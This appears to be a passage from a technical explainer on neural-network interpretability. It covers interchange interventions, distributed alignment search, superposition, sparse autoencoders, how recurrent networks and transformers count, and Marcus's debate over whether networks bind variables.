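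An abstraction deliberately leaves out detail. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm, and both patterns for an unequal pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1), translate into $B_1 = 0$. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) discusses an example with 99 people voting on a petition. The high-level model divides them into three groups of 33 and keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the petition passes. Setting one group's total to 20 corresponds to making any 20 of its members vote yes. The high-level model can ignore which members they are because the outcome is the same.

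IIA is often below 100%. Millière and Buckner treat the score as the degree to which the algorithm approximately abstracts the network. A more complicated algorithm that included every exception would fit better, but Geiger and colleagues give reasons why the simpler one might still be the better explanation. Simpler algorithms may generally lead to better predictions, and if the larger system corrects the exceptions as errors, the simple algorithm describes the behavior the network tends towards. The choice of algorithm also affects claims about misrepresentation, because an algorithm that reproduces every failure gives no basis for calling any of them a mistake.

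### Redundant causes

A transplant can fail to change the output even though the component holds the variable. Yetman's example is a house that burns down because of a kitchen fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Either would have been enough, so preventing one would not have saved the house, although both were causes. Similarly, suppose a counting network has two copies of Count and produces as many Rs as the larger copy indicates. If both copies are at 5 and a researcher sets one to 2, the network still produces five Rs.

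Such redundancy is common. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers switched off many attention heads (the parts of a transformer that carry out attention) with little effect on performance. Yetman adds that some training methods, such as dropout, are designed to encourage redundancy. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them.

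Yetman replies that researchers can run a network on the same input as often as they like and test one cause at a time. If the behaviour has several sufficient causes, that tells us how the network works and does not undermine the claim that it has representations. But testing one cause at a time is not enough. Changing each copy of Count separately has no effect, which is also what would happen if neither copy mattered. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to change both copies at once.

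Testing every combination of units quickly becomes impractical. A hidden state of only 20 units has more than a million subsets, which is one reason researchers often learn a rotation of the hidden state and transplant along the resulting directions. A failed transplant is therefore good evidence that the chosen component doesn't carry the variable by itself, but weak evidence that the network lacks it.

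### States that no input produces

A transplant combines activations from two runs, so it may put the network in a state that no input produces. In the small network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never both 1, because $x_1$ cannot be both larger and smaller than $x_2$. But if the source input begins with 1, 0 and the base input begins with 0, 1, transplanting $h_1$ alone makes both units 1. This happens in 16 of the 256 transplants of $h_1$, and all 16 count as successes in the 68.75% success rate.

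Transplanting $h_1$ and $h_2$ together avoids the problem, because the result is always the state the network would have had if its first two inputs had come from the source and its last two from the base. Few networks can be split into independent parts like this. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce unnatural states unless the natural ones fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. The researchers also measured three common kinds of intervention on real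 networks, including transplants along learned directions, and found unnatural states with all three.

Some of these states are harmless. Replacing the values 1, 0 in $h_1$ and $h_2$ with 0.5, 0.5 creates a state that no input produces, but the sum is still 1, so the output does not change. Other unnatural states can trigger parts of the network that play no role in its normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues construct a network that sorts states into two classes, A and B, by adding up the outputs of three units. A positive total means A. For natural states, the third unit always outputs 0. They then add the average difference between the classes to a B state:

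$(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$

The network now answers A, as a researcher would have predicted. But the first two units output 0, and the third unit produces the entire total of 0.5. If the researcher moves the altered state to the nearest average of natural A states, the total falls to 0 and the network no longer answers A. The original success is therefore weak evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

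An unnatural state can also cause trouble that appears only later. When the example is extended to include a third class, C, the altered state still leads to A in some contexts but leads to C in others where no natural state would. A researcher who tested only the first kind of context would miss this.

Grant, Han and colleagues propose training the directions used for a transplant so that the result stays close to natural states. For each transplant, they average natural states that already have the intended values of the variables, and penalize the distance from that average. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. On an artificial task, training with only this kind of penalty reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Directions that produced less divergence also tended to work better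 on groups of classes that were not used to find them.

This reduces the risk but does not remove it, since even a small departure from natural states might activate an unused part of the network. Grant, Han and colleagues have no general method for recognising harmful departures, and whether a departure does harm depends on the claim. A researcher who claims only that certain directions affect the output can tolerate larger departures than a researcher who claims to have found the steps by which the network normally computes it. Grant, Han and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions depart from natural states and repeat the interventions in different contexts.

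Lorenz and Tull distinguish full agreement between two models from a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, which covers only settings of each component that some input produces. The small network disagrees with the algorithm at a setting that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues translate $h_1$ and $h_2$ into $B_1 = 1$ whenever the two units are equal. If somebody forces both units to 1 while $x_3 = x_4$, the algorithm predicts "match", but $y = 2 - 1.98 = 0.02$ and the network answers "no match". Geiger and colleagues allow $\tau$ to be undefined for some states, so their definition need not cover this one. The claim that $h_1$ and $h_2$ act as $B_1$ then applies only to the network's normal range of operation.

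### How many transplants are enough?

A researcher can test all 256 transplants in the small network but only a sample of the possible transplants in a language model, so the IIA reported for a language model is an estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats IIA as the average score over a stated range of inputs and interventions, and calculates how far the estimate might be from the true average. If the number of transplants $n$ is fixed in advance, the error is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A researcher needs 738 transplants to be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

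That guarantee does not hold if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. The paper therefore uses confidence sequences, which are series of ranges, one for each sample size, that all contain the true average with the stated probability. This lets the researcher stop at any point. The simplest version requires many tests, but another gives narrower ranges when the scores vary little, so it needs fewer. In one experiment, the second version took 64 tests instead of 1,141 to certify that a simplified network for recognising handwritten digits agreed with the original at least 90% of the time. Researchers who test many components and report only the best also need a correction, such as dividing the permitted error probability $\delta$ by the number of components.

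The kind of intervention can matter more than the number of interventions. The simplified digit network kept 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. When each of those 256 units had a 10% chance of being swapped in a given test, the simplified network agreed with the original an estimated 99.0% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. An IIA therefore means little unless the researcher states which interventions it covers.

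The method in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* can certify that a network and an algorithm agree on 99% of tests of a certain kind, but this does not establish that the algorithm describes the network's own organization. Mathematical results suggest that a sufficiently flexible translation between the two could produce high agreement for almost any algorithm.

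## How can a variable be found when it is spread over many neurons?

Suppose a network has two neurons and two variables, a count $c$ and a phase $p$, and both variables affect both neurons: $h_1 = c + p$ and $h_2 = c - p$. On the base input, $c = 2$ and $p = 1$, so the activations are (3, 1). On the source input, $c = 5$ and $p = -1$, so they are (4, 6). A researcher who thinks $h_1$ holds the count copies that neuron's activation from the source into the base and gets (4, 1). That state corresponds to $c = 2.5$ and $p = 1.5$, so the count is wrong and the phase has changed. Copying $h_2$ instead gives (3, 6), which also gets both variables wrong, and copying both neurons transfers the source's phase as well as its count.

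The count is still easy to isolate, because $h_1 + h_2 = 2c$ and $h_1 - h_2 = 2p$. If the researcher combines the source's sum, 10, with the base's difference, 2, the activations become (6, 4), which gives $c = 5$ and $p = 1$, as intended.

This is a distributed representation, in which each quantity is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several quantities. On a graph of $h_2$ against $h_1$, the count runs along one diagonal and the phase along the other. Transplanting single neurons therefore fails here even though the network has a count variable, and the transplant of neurons 12 and 18 may have failed for the same reason.

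### Privileged bases and superposition

A basis is a choice of axes for describing a vector, and the neurons provide one such choice. In a purely linear network, that choice has no special status, because any rotation of the hidden state can be undone in the next layer's weights, leaving every output the same.

One example is the network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that answers perfectly but fails a transplant. It should answer "true" only when both inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20°, and its output is $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$, where a positive number means "true". The inputs 0, 1 give a hidden state of (−0.34, 0.94), and the inputs 1, 1 give (0.60, 1.28). If a researcher copies $h_1$ from the second run into the first, the output is $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, or "false". The algorithm's answer is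 "true", because both inputs should now count as 1. The transplant fails only because of the choice of axes. If the researcher rotates the hidden states back by 20° before the swap and undoes that rotation afterward, the network's output matches the algorithm's every time.

Most networks also apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes the axes matter. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. A layer like this has a privileged basis, so we have some reason to expect variables to line up with neurons, but they need not. The recurrent networks in the counting experiments apply functions neuron by neuron and still spread the count over many neurons. We have less reason to expect alignment in a transformer's residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its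 output, because no such function acts on its coordinates one at a time.

Superposition is a further complication. Sharkey and colleagues describe the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once. For example, two neurons could represent three features as directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, projecting the state onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the correct readings. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1.

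A rotation can't undo superposition. If three features are stored in a plane, for example, their directions can't all be perpendicular, because a plane has only two perpendicular directions. Moving the state along one feature's direction also changes the readings for the other two.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the hidden state and tests whether some of the rotated coordinates act as a given variable. The transplant is

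$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q h_{\text{source}}\big)$

Here $Q$ is the rotation, and $D$ is a matrix that keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. The formula rotates both hidden states, takes the variable's coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotates the result back.

In the two-neuron example, $Q$ turns the state clockwise by 45°. The base (3, 1) becomes (2.83, −1.41) and the source (4, 6) becomes (7.07, 1.41). Replacing the base's first rotated coordinate with the source's gives (7.07, −1.41), and rotating back gives (6, 4).

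In a real network, nobody knows the right directions in advance, so DAS finds them by gradient descent, the method of small corrections also used to train networks. It starts from an arbitrary rotation $Q$. For each pair of inputs, the hypothesised algorithm determines what the network should output if the transplant transfers only the variable. The network then runs with the transplant, and DAS adjusts $Q$ to make that output more likely. The network's weights stay fixed, and $Q$ must remain a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

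Grant and colleagues trained each rotation on 10,000 transplants and used another 1,000 for validation and testing. The reported IIA therefore comes from transplants that the rotation was not fitted to. They drew these 1,000 the same way as the training transplants, so they tested the rotation on new sequences and moments but not on new counts.

The researcher also has to choose how many coordinates to assign to the variable. Grant and colleagues mostly tried 16 and 64 and kept the better result. A later version of the method, Boundless DAS, learns the number during training. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the boundary between the coordinates that belong to the variable and those that do not (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023).

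Even a perfect IIA may not establish what a subspace represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports an IIA of 100% on two tasks. One was comparing two pairs of objects, this time with a trained network. The subspaces for "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" could not be broken down into representations of the individual objects, so the network had computed the relations themselves. In the other task, a language model judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The subspace that acted as the entailment relation contained representations of the two words. Transplanting both words also transplants their relation, so the transplants succeeded even though the subspace did not encode the relation separately.

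### One counter or two?

Grant and colleagues applied DAS to two types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, mostly with hidden states of 128 units. They trained five networks of each type on every version of the counting task and required over 99% accuracy before analysing them. The evaluation used 15 sequences for each of the 20 counts, including the four left out of training, so a network that always failed on one of those four could have scored at most 95%.

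They compared the Up-Down program, which has a single Count, with the Up-Up program, which tallies Ds and Rs separately. Each transplant took a variable's value from a random moment in one sequence and put it into a random moment in another. Some transplants moved Count from the first half of one sequence to the second half of another. If these transplants work, a number built up from Ds can also serve as the number of Rs still to come.

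The table gives the IIA for each variable as a percentage. "Separate tokens" means the sequence used three interchangeable kinds of D and a different token, R. "Shared token" means both halves of the sequence used the same token.

| Network and task | Alignment map | Up-Down: Count | Up-Down: Phase | Up-Up: tally of Ds | Up-Up: tally of Rs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, separate tokens | rotation | 94.6 | 93.7 | 48.1 | 41.7 |
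| LSTM, separate tokens | rotation | 99.3 | 99.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GRU, shared token | rotation | 37.0 | 37.3 | 25.0 | 40.2 |
| LSTM, shared token | rotation | 95.8 | 95.0 | 86.0 | 80.1 |
| GRU, separate tokens | linear | 99.1 | 98.8 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| LSTM, separate tokens | linear | 99.3 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| GRU, shared token | linear | 99.1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| LSTM, shared token | linear | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 97.0 |

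With separate tokens and a rotation, the program with one counter fits far better than the program with two. This is good evidence that these networks keep a single running count, although nobody gave them symbols for numbers. The pattern was the same with one kind of D instead of three.

Using the same token for both halves makes no difference to the programs, but neither program then fits the GRUs under a rotation, even though the GRUs still do the task. This matches the plot of the GRUs' hidden states, which followed neither program's path. The LSTMs still fit Up-Down well on this version, but they also fit Up-Up fairly well.

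### Why a looser map fits both programs

The last four rows of the table use a more flexible alignment map, $f(h) = X(h + b)$, where $X$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ is a vector of offsets. Rotations preserve right angles, so they can separate two variables only if the network represents them in perpendicular directions. The more flexible map can also separate variables whose directions are not perpendicular.

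Changing the first example so that $h_1 = c + p$ and $h_2 = p$ shows the difference. The base, with $c = 2$ and $p = 1$, is still (3, 1), but the source, with $c = 5$ and $p = -1$, is now (4, −1). To change the count but not the phase, the researcher must change only $h_1$. But $h_1$ also contains the phase, so copying it from the source gives (4, 1), where $c$ is 3 instead of 5. The researcher must instead read the count from the source as $h_1 - h_2$ and write it into the base by changing $h_1$, which gives (6, 1). A rotation can't do this with one coordinate, because it reads and writes along the same direction.

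The extra flexibility makes it harder to tell the programs apart. Count is the tally of Ds minus the tally of Rs, so subtraction turns a linear map that recovers the two tallies into one that recovers Count. Suppose the tallies are 5 and 2, so three Rs remain. A researcher testing Up-Down sets Count to 1 and keeps the tally of Rs at 2, which makes the tally of Ds 3. A researcher testing Up-Up sets the tally of Ds to 3. Both researchers put the network into the same state and predict one more R. Grant and colleagues suggest that this relationship between Count and the tallies explains why the linear map fits both programs.

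They therefore do not conclude that the shared-token GRUs have separate Count and Phase variables like those in the other networks. The linear result shows that researchers can recover these variables from the hidden state and use them to control the output, but it is weaker evidence of which program the network follows.

The linear map fits some programs better than others. Grant and colleagues also tested a program modelled on the path they had seen in the shared-token GRUs. In the first half, the program moves one step along a scale of 20 for each D. At the trigger it returns to zero, then moves in larger steps so that it reaches 20 after the right number of tokens. After five Ds, for example, it moves four units at a time. Under a linear map, this program scored 72.2% for a GRU trained with separate tokens and 89.4% for one trained with a shared token. The second score does not clearly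 rule the program out, since it is only slightly below some of the scores for Up-Up. Oddly, the program closest to the visible path scored lower than two programs that did not resemble it. One possible reason is that the number of tokens left depends on the position multiplied by the original count, and a linear map can't express such a product.

### Graded variables

The networks' Count is less exact than a variable in an ordinary program, which holds 17 as reliably as it holds 3. In a GRU trained with separate tokens, transplants failed more often when the counts were large and when the source count was further from the base count. Grant and colleagues would expect a fully discrete variable to produce evenly spread errors, so they call this one graded, or "symbol-like". They compare the pattern with human number judgements, which are also worse for larger numbers and depend on the distance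 between the numbers compared.

The networks may have been trained less on large numbers, since every sequence that reaches 15 also passes through the smaller counts. The rotation's training data had the same imbalance, so some of the extra errors may come from DAS rather than the networks.

Plotting a variable along its learned direction shows other departures from an exact counter. In the 20-unit LSTM that contains neurons 12 and 18, a linear map with a single coordinate for Count reached an IIA of 82.6%, about twice the score from transplanting those two neurons. Along this direction, the state moves in roughly equal steps with each D. It moves one step too many at the trigger, then moves back two steps at the first R, which returns it to the correct value. The direction for Phase also reflects some of the count in the second half. When Grant and colleagues translated the two variables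 back into activations, they found that many neurons contributed to both.

Wider networks tended to fit the Up-Down program better, even though many narrower ones also solved the task. Grant and colleagues speculate that two variables are more likely to be perpendicular when there are more dimensions. If so, narrow and wide networks may contain the same program, and the rotation may just be less able to separate the program's variables in the narrow ones.

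### Transformers that recount

The small transformers do not keep a running count. With DAS and a rotation, the IIA for Count was only 11% to 13%. Grant and colleagues also replaced the whole hidden state at the latest position, after the first of two layers, with the state from another sequence. If that state had held the running count, the transformer should have continued as in the other sequence, but it continued as in the original sequence in 96.4% of trials, or 94.9% if it had been trained with filler tokens.

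The design of a transformer explains why. To keep a running count, it has to compute the count at each position from the finished count at the position before. But attention can only use what the previous layer produced at other positions, so each update takes another layer. A two-layer transformer has too few layers to count to 20 this way. Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer without enough layers has to recompute the total from the tokens at each step.

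The researchers worked out how a one-layer transformer without position information could do this. Attention multiplies each earlier token's vector by a weight, adds up the results, and divides by the total weight. Every D makes the same contribution to the sum and every R makes another, so the sum can show whether the Rs have caught up. The researchers trained such a network on a simplified task. When they added the contribution of an extra D or R directly to the sum, the end token moved to the predicted position every time.

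This network has no count variable in the programming sense, because it does not store a count from one step to the next. But the sum at each step can be a variable in a causal model, since it depends on the tokens and determines when the network stops.

Large language models have many more layers, and researchers are still working out how they count. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items in a list. Every model whose limit the researchers could establish abruptly stopped counting correctly at some length. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. In six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, a linear probe could read the count from the final token of the prompt at every depth tested. Yet moving the hidden state along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. Replacing the entire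 last-layer state with the one from another prompt did carry over the first token of that prompt's answer, even when the researchers then restored the probe's coordinate to its old value.

Dai and Fan's interventions suggest that a linear probe can read a direction that the output does not depend on. This weakens an inference in *RepProbe* (2026), a study of video language models that count repeated actions. A linear probe recovered the count from the final layer much more accurately than the models reported it. Since the models' own output step is also linear, *RepProbe* concludes that the count is available and that the models fail to convert it into an answer.

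Dai and Fan had more success when they shifted the count direction across all the item positions, at middle depth, rather than at the final token. This changed the answer in three of the six models. In these models, the count seems to be spread over positions in the text as well as over neurons, so a search at a single position could miss it. But looking at many positions brings back an old confound. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) points out that when a model lists items as it reasons, each item adds two tokens, so the running count rises with the length of the text.

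### Single neurons and sparse autoencoders

DAS can only find a variable that somebody has already proposed, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions without such a proposal. It is a small network that computes a long list of numbers, called latents, from a hidden state $h$. It then approximates $h$ as a sum of directions, one for each latent, weighted by the latents. The network is trained to make this approximation accurate while keeping few latents active at once. There are usually far more latents than neurons, so the method can, in principle, separate features in superposition, which a rotation cannot.

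Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that compares these methods on the same variables. For all methods except DAS and the whole-vector baseline, they trained a mask that selects which neurons, latents or other components to transplant. The table shows IIA for the language model Llama-3.1 8B, averaged across layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. The last two rows are from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports later entries to the benchmark.

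| What the researchers transplanted | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected directions of greatest variation | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected latents of a sparse autoencoder | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
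| Whole hidden state | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear function in training | not reported | 84 (89) | 53 (65) |
| DAS with an extra non-linear layer in training | 81 (94) | 83 (89) | not reported |

DAS did best among the original methods, unsurprisingly, since it alone fits its directions to the hypothesised variable. The comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoders is more informative because both used a mask trained the same way. Sparse autoencoder latents were generally no better than neurons, and often worse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also defends the neuron as a unit of analysis, as its title indicates.

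None of the methods found convincing evidence of a variable for carrying. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a person carries 1 to the tens. If a model has a variable for this, replacing its value with the one from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Results for another model, Gemma-2 2B, were no better than chance, and those for Llama were only slightly encouraging. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may represent the variable in a way that linear methods miss, or may not have one. The second is possible because models can add correctly without carrying as people do.

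The later entries gained about nine points on continents and even more on a city's country, but the best entry for carrying did not improve on DAS. The simple non-linear version did about as well as the version with an extra layer. Arad and colleagues still call for more controls, because a flexible enough map may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the network.

The benchmark tests sparse autoencoders on variables that researchers chose beforehand, which is not the autoencoders' main purpose. But they also have other problems. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power. The latents also depend on the training data. According to Sharkey and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on general text tend to lack good latents for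 refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat text have them. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), reported that sparse autoencoders can "interpret" transformers with random weights. As with probes, an interpretable result therefore need not reflect anything the network has learned. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after negative results on practical tasks.

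### Do networks divide into separate features at all?

Some of these difficulties may arise because sparse autoencoders assume that a hidden state is a sum of separate features, each with its own direction and only a few active at a time. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and that superposition may be a useful way of talking rather than a fact about networks. They accept that many concepts have linear directions, but cite evidence that some concepts in some models do not. Even where features have directions, the arrangement of the directions may matter. For example, the counts from 1 to 20 form an ordered line in some of the counting networks. A sparse autoencoder could give each stretch of that line its own latent, or have separate latents for a count of 3 before and after the trigger. The resulting list of latents would be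 accurate but would not show that one variable takes all these values.

DAS needs a weaker assumption. It tests one variable at a time and can treat everything else in the hidden state as a remainder, so the rest of the network need not divide into separate parts. But it assumes that the variable has the same directions in every context. For instance, a direction that represents the count before the trigger should also represent it afterward.

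*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measures how far such an assumption holds. It compares the direction from circles to squares among red objects with the same direction among blue objects, using the cosine of the angle between them, $\alpha$, which is 1 if the two directions are parallel. In trained networks $\alpha$ seldom reaches 1, and in one image network it levelled off well below 1.

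Yang and colleagues show that a probe trained to identify shape using only red objects has an error rate of about $\Phi(-\alpha s)$ on blue objects. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $s$ measures how well separated the blue shapes are, relative to their spread along the probe's direction. If $s = 2$, the error rate is about 2% when the directions are parallel ($\alpha = 1$) and about 16% when $\alpha = 0.5$. A probe can therefore work well in both contexts even if the network's directions for shape are not exactly parallel.

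Yang and colleagues also proved, for the two non-linear functions they studied, that the directions are less parallel after the function than before it, and they found evidence of the same effect in Gemma 4, a recent language model. Functions applied neuron by neuron therefore help the search for variables by making a variable somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons, but hinder it by making the variable's direction less consistent across contexts.

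## Can networks attach any value to any name?

The recurrent networks in the counting experiments handled the four counts that Grant and colleagues left out of training, but each lay between counts used in training. A variable in an ordinary program can hold a number outside the range of all earlier runs, and the same instructions apply to whatever it holds. Some cognitive scientists say that a mind or a network operates on variables only if it can do the same.

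### The duck and the capybara

This question comes out of a dispute about whether networks can represent relations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a simple way to represent a scene, by adding up one vector for each thing in it. If "duck" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "capybara" is (0, 1, 0, 0), a scene with both is (1, 1, 0, 0). But then a duck sitting on a capybara has the same representation as a capybara sitting on a duck. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing directed relations like this one. Human thought, by contrast, seems systematic, in that anyone who can think of a duck on a capybara can also think of the reverse.

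Many of the replies describe some way for a network to keep the order. One is to multiply each vector by a matrix that depends on its role and add the results, giving $r = Ax + By$. Suppose $A$ leaves a vector unchanged and $B$ moves each entry two places to the right. A duck on a capybara becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). This is name-value binding, with "on top" and "underneath" as the names and the animals as the values. The example shows that a network could represent such relations, but not that networks learn to do so, or that those that do would treat an unfamiliar value like a familiar one.

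### Marcus's argument

In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2001) stated the stricter demand in terms of functions that are universally quantified and one-to-one. A function is universally quantified if it applies to everything in its domain, and one-to-one if no two inputs share an output. The identity function, $f(x) = x$, is both, and so is the rule that forms "walking" from "walk" by adding "-ing". The function that sorts whole numbers into odd and even is not one-to-one, because it has only two outputs.

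One-to-one functions matter because every new input requires a new output. A learner could classify an unfamiliar number as odd by reusing the answer for a similar number, but no stored answer is correct for an unfamiliar input to the identity function. If a learner still gets such inputs right, whatever they are, it has the ability Marcus calls free generalisation. Memory of particular cases can't explain this ability, but an operation that applies to a variable regardless of its value would.

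Marcus showed people four binary numbers, each paired with itself (1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000), and asked what goes with 1111. They answered 1111. A small network with one input unit and one output unit per digit generally produced 1110, which fits the examples equally well because the last digit was 0 in all of them.

The reason lies in back-propagation, the usual way of training networks. In a network that connects inputs directly to outputs, it changes the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ by

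$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, e_j\, x_i$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction, $e_j$ is the error at output $j$ and $x_i$ is the activation of input $i$. In the four examples $x_4$ is always 0, so the weights from the fourth input never change. The correct value of the fourth output is always 0, so the network learns to produce 0 there. Its success at copying the first three digits has no effect on the fourth, because the formula for the fourth output doesn't contain the other outputs' errors. Marcus calls this training independence. In a network with a hidden layer, the outputs can influence one another through the hidden units they share, but the network still has to learn the connections from those units to each output separately.

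More experience with the fourth digit does not solve the problem. Marcus trained another network to copy or invert a binary number, depending on an extra input. Its training covered inverting all 16 four-digit numbers, but copying only those that ended in 0. It still could not copy 1111.

Marcus still accepted that networks can operate on variables. A network with a single input unit, a single output unit and one weight between them computes $y = wx$. If it learns $w = 1$ from the example of 2 paired with 2, it will also copy 3,252. The units act as variables, their activations as values, and the weight as the relation between the variables. Networks with many units per variable can also copy any input if they have the right weights, but back-propagation will not find those weights from a restricted set of examples. Marcus also claimed that a network that does generalise freely implements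 operations over variables, and so is not an alternative to them.

The argument also depends on the premise that people generalise freely, which Marcus supports with evidence from language. English speakers can add "-ing" even to an invented verb such as "outgorbachev". In an experiment by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga", or ABB. They then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, and paid attention for longer to those with the other pattern. Marcus accepts that people do not always generalise this way. When experimenters secretly altered the feedback on a pointing task at one or two locations, people adjusted their aim mostly near those locations.

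### A network built for the infant patterns

In *Babies, Variables, and Connectionist Networks*, Gasser and Colunga replied to the conclusion that Marcus and others drew from the infant study with a network that learns the patterns by simple association. Each unit has an activation and a phase, which is an angle that marks which units belong together. Fixed connections give two occurrences of the same syllable the same phase and give different syllables opposite phases. Three further units stand for the first, second and third positions in the sentence and take on the phases of the syllables there. After "li li na", the first two position units share a phase and the third has the opposite phase.

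The network also has a unit for each pair of positions, which becomes active when the two phases differ. For the pattern ABA, the unit for positions 1 and 2 and the unit for positions 2 and 3 are active together, and training strengthens the connection between them. Gasser and Colunga trained ten networks on each of three patterns. Each network saw only four sentences, repeated 50 times. The pair units were then more active for new sentences that followed the trained pattern than for new sentences that didn't.

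Gasser and Colunga deny that any of these units is a variable in the usual sense. The same three position units are used for every pattern, and sameness is a matter of degree, since two phases can be more or less alike. They also derive predictions that a model with ordinary variables would not obviously make. For instance, infants should find a sentence more familiar if it shares syllables with the training sentences, and should confuse the four-syllable pattern ABCC with AABB.

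The reply shows that learning the pattern requires only association once something else has detected which syllables are the same. But Gasser and Colunga built in that detection, with a prepared unit and the right connections for every syllable. They believe that a network could learn those connections from speech with many repeated syllables, but they did not test this. Their network detects sameness regardless of the particular syllables because they designed it that way, which leaves open Marcus's question of whether the design implements an operation over variables.

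### Ordinary networks and the same patterns

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested networks without any such preparation. Each prompt gave one complete example and the first two tokens of another. For instance, the right answer is "li" after "ga ti ga li na" and "na" after "ga ti ti li na", although the networks saw arbitrary tokens rather than syllables. New prompts combined familiar tokens in unfamiliar ways, so answering correctly did not require responding to an unfamiliar token.

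A harder test was closer to Marcus's. During training, some tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B, and the researchers then swapped the groups. When this restriction covered every token, transformers with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed after the swap, but those with larger vocabularies succeeded. A plain multilayer network without attention showed the same pattern and made no errors with 10,000 tokens. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture.

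Unlike Marcus's networks, theirs use a single vector for each token, both when the token occurs in the input and when the network scores it as a possible output. Training on a token in one role therefore changes the vector used in the other. Marcus's argument assumed separate connections for every unit, so these results do not contradict it, but they show that a common and modest form of sharing is enough to avoid the problem for familiar tokens.

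Li and Webb also looked for a role variable inside the networks. They averaged the hidden states at the third token over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB prompts, and added the difference to the state for a new prompt. If the network represents the role separately from the token, this should switch its answer to the one the other rule requires. They tested each network when it first reached 95% accuracy. The answer switched in nearly all cases for vocabularies of 500 or more, but in only 5% of cases for a vocabulary of 100. The networks with a vocabulary of 100 could already complete new prompts correctly, apparently by a method based on the statistics of particular tokens. After much longer training, the intervention began to work on these networks too.

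*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of similar roles in a large language model, Llama3-70B. It identifies three groups of attention heads. The first converts tokens into abstract roles, the second continues the pattern of roles, and the third retrieves the token that fills the predicted role. Li and Webb's small transformers had heads like the first group but applied the rule differently.

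### Following a chain of assignments

In a computer program, the value of one name may be another name. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on such programs. Each program had 16 assignments, such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and a final line with the name whose value the transformer had to give. In this example, finding the value of z takes three steps, from z to q to b to 8. Chains had up to four steps, and the other assignments were distractors, some of which branched off the chain leading to the answer. The names were the 26 letters and the values were the ten digits.

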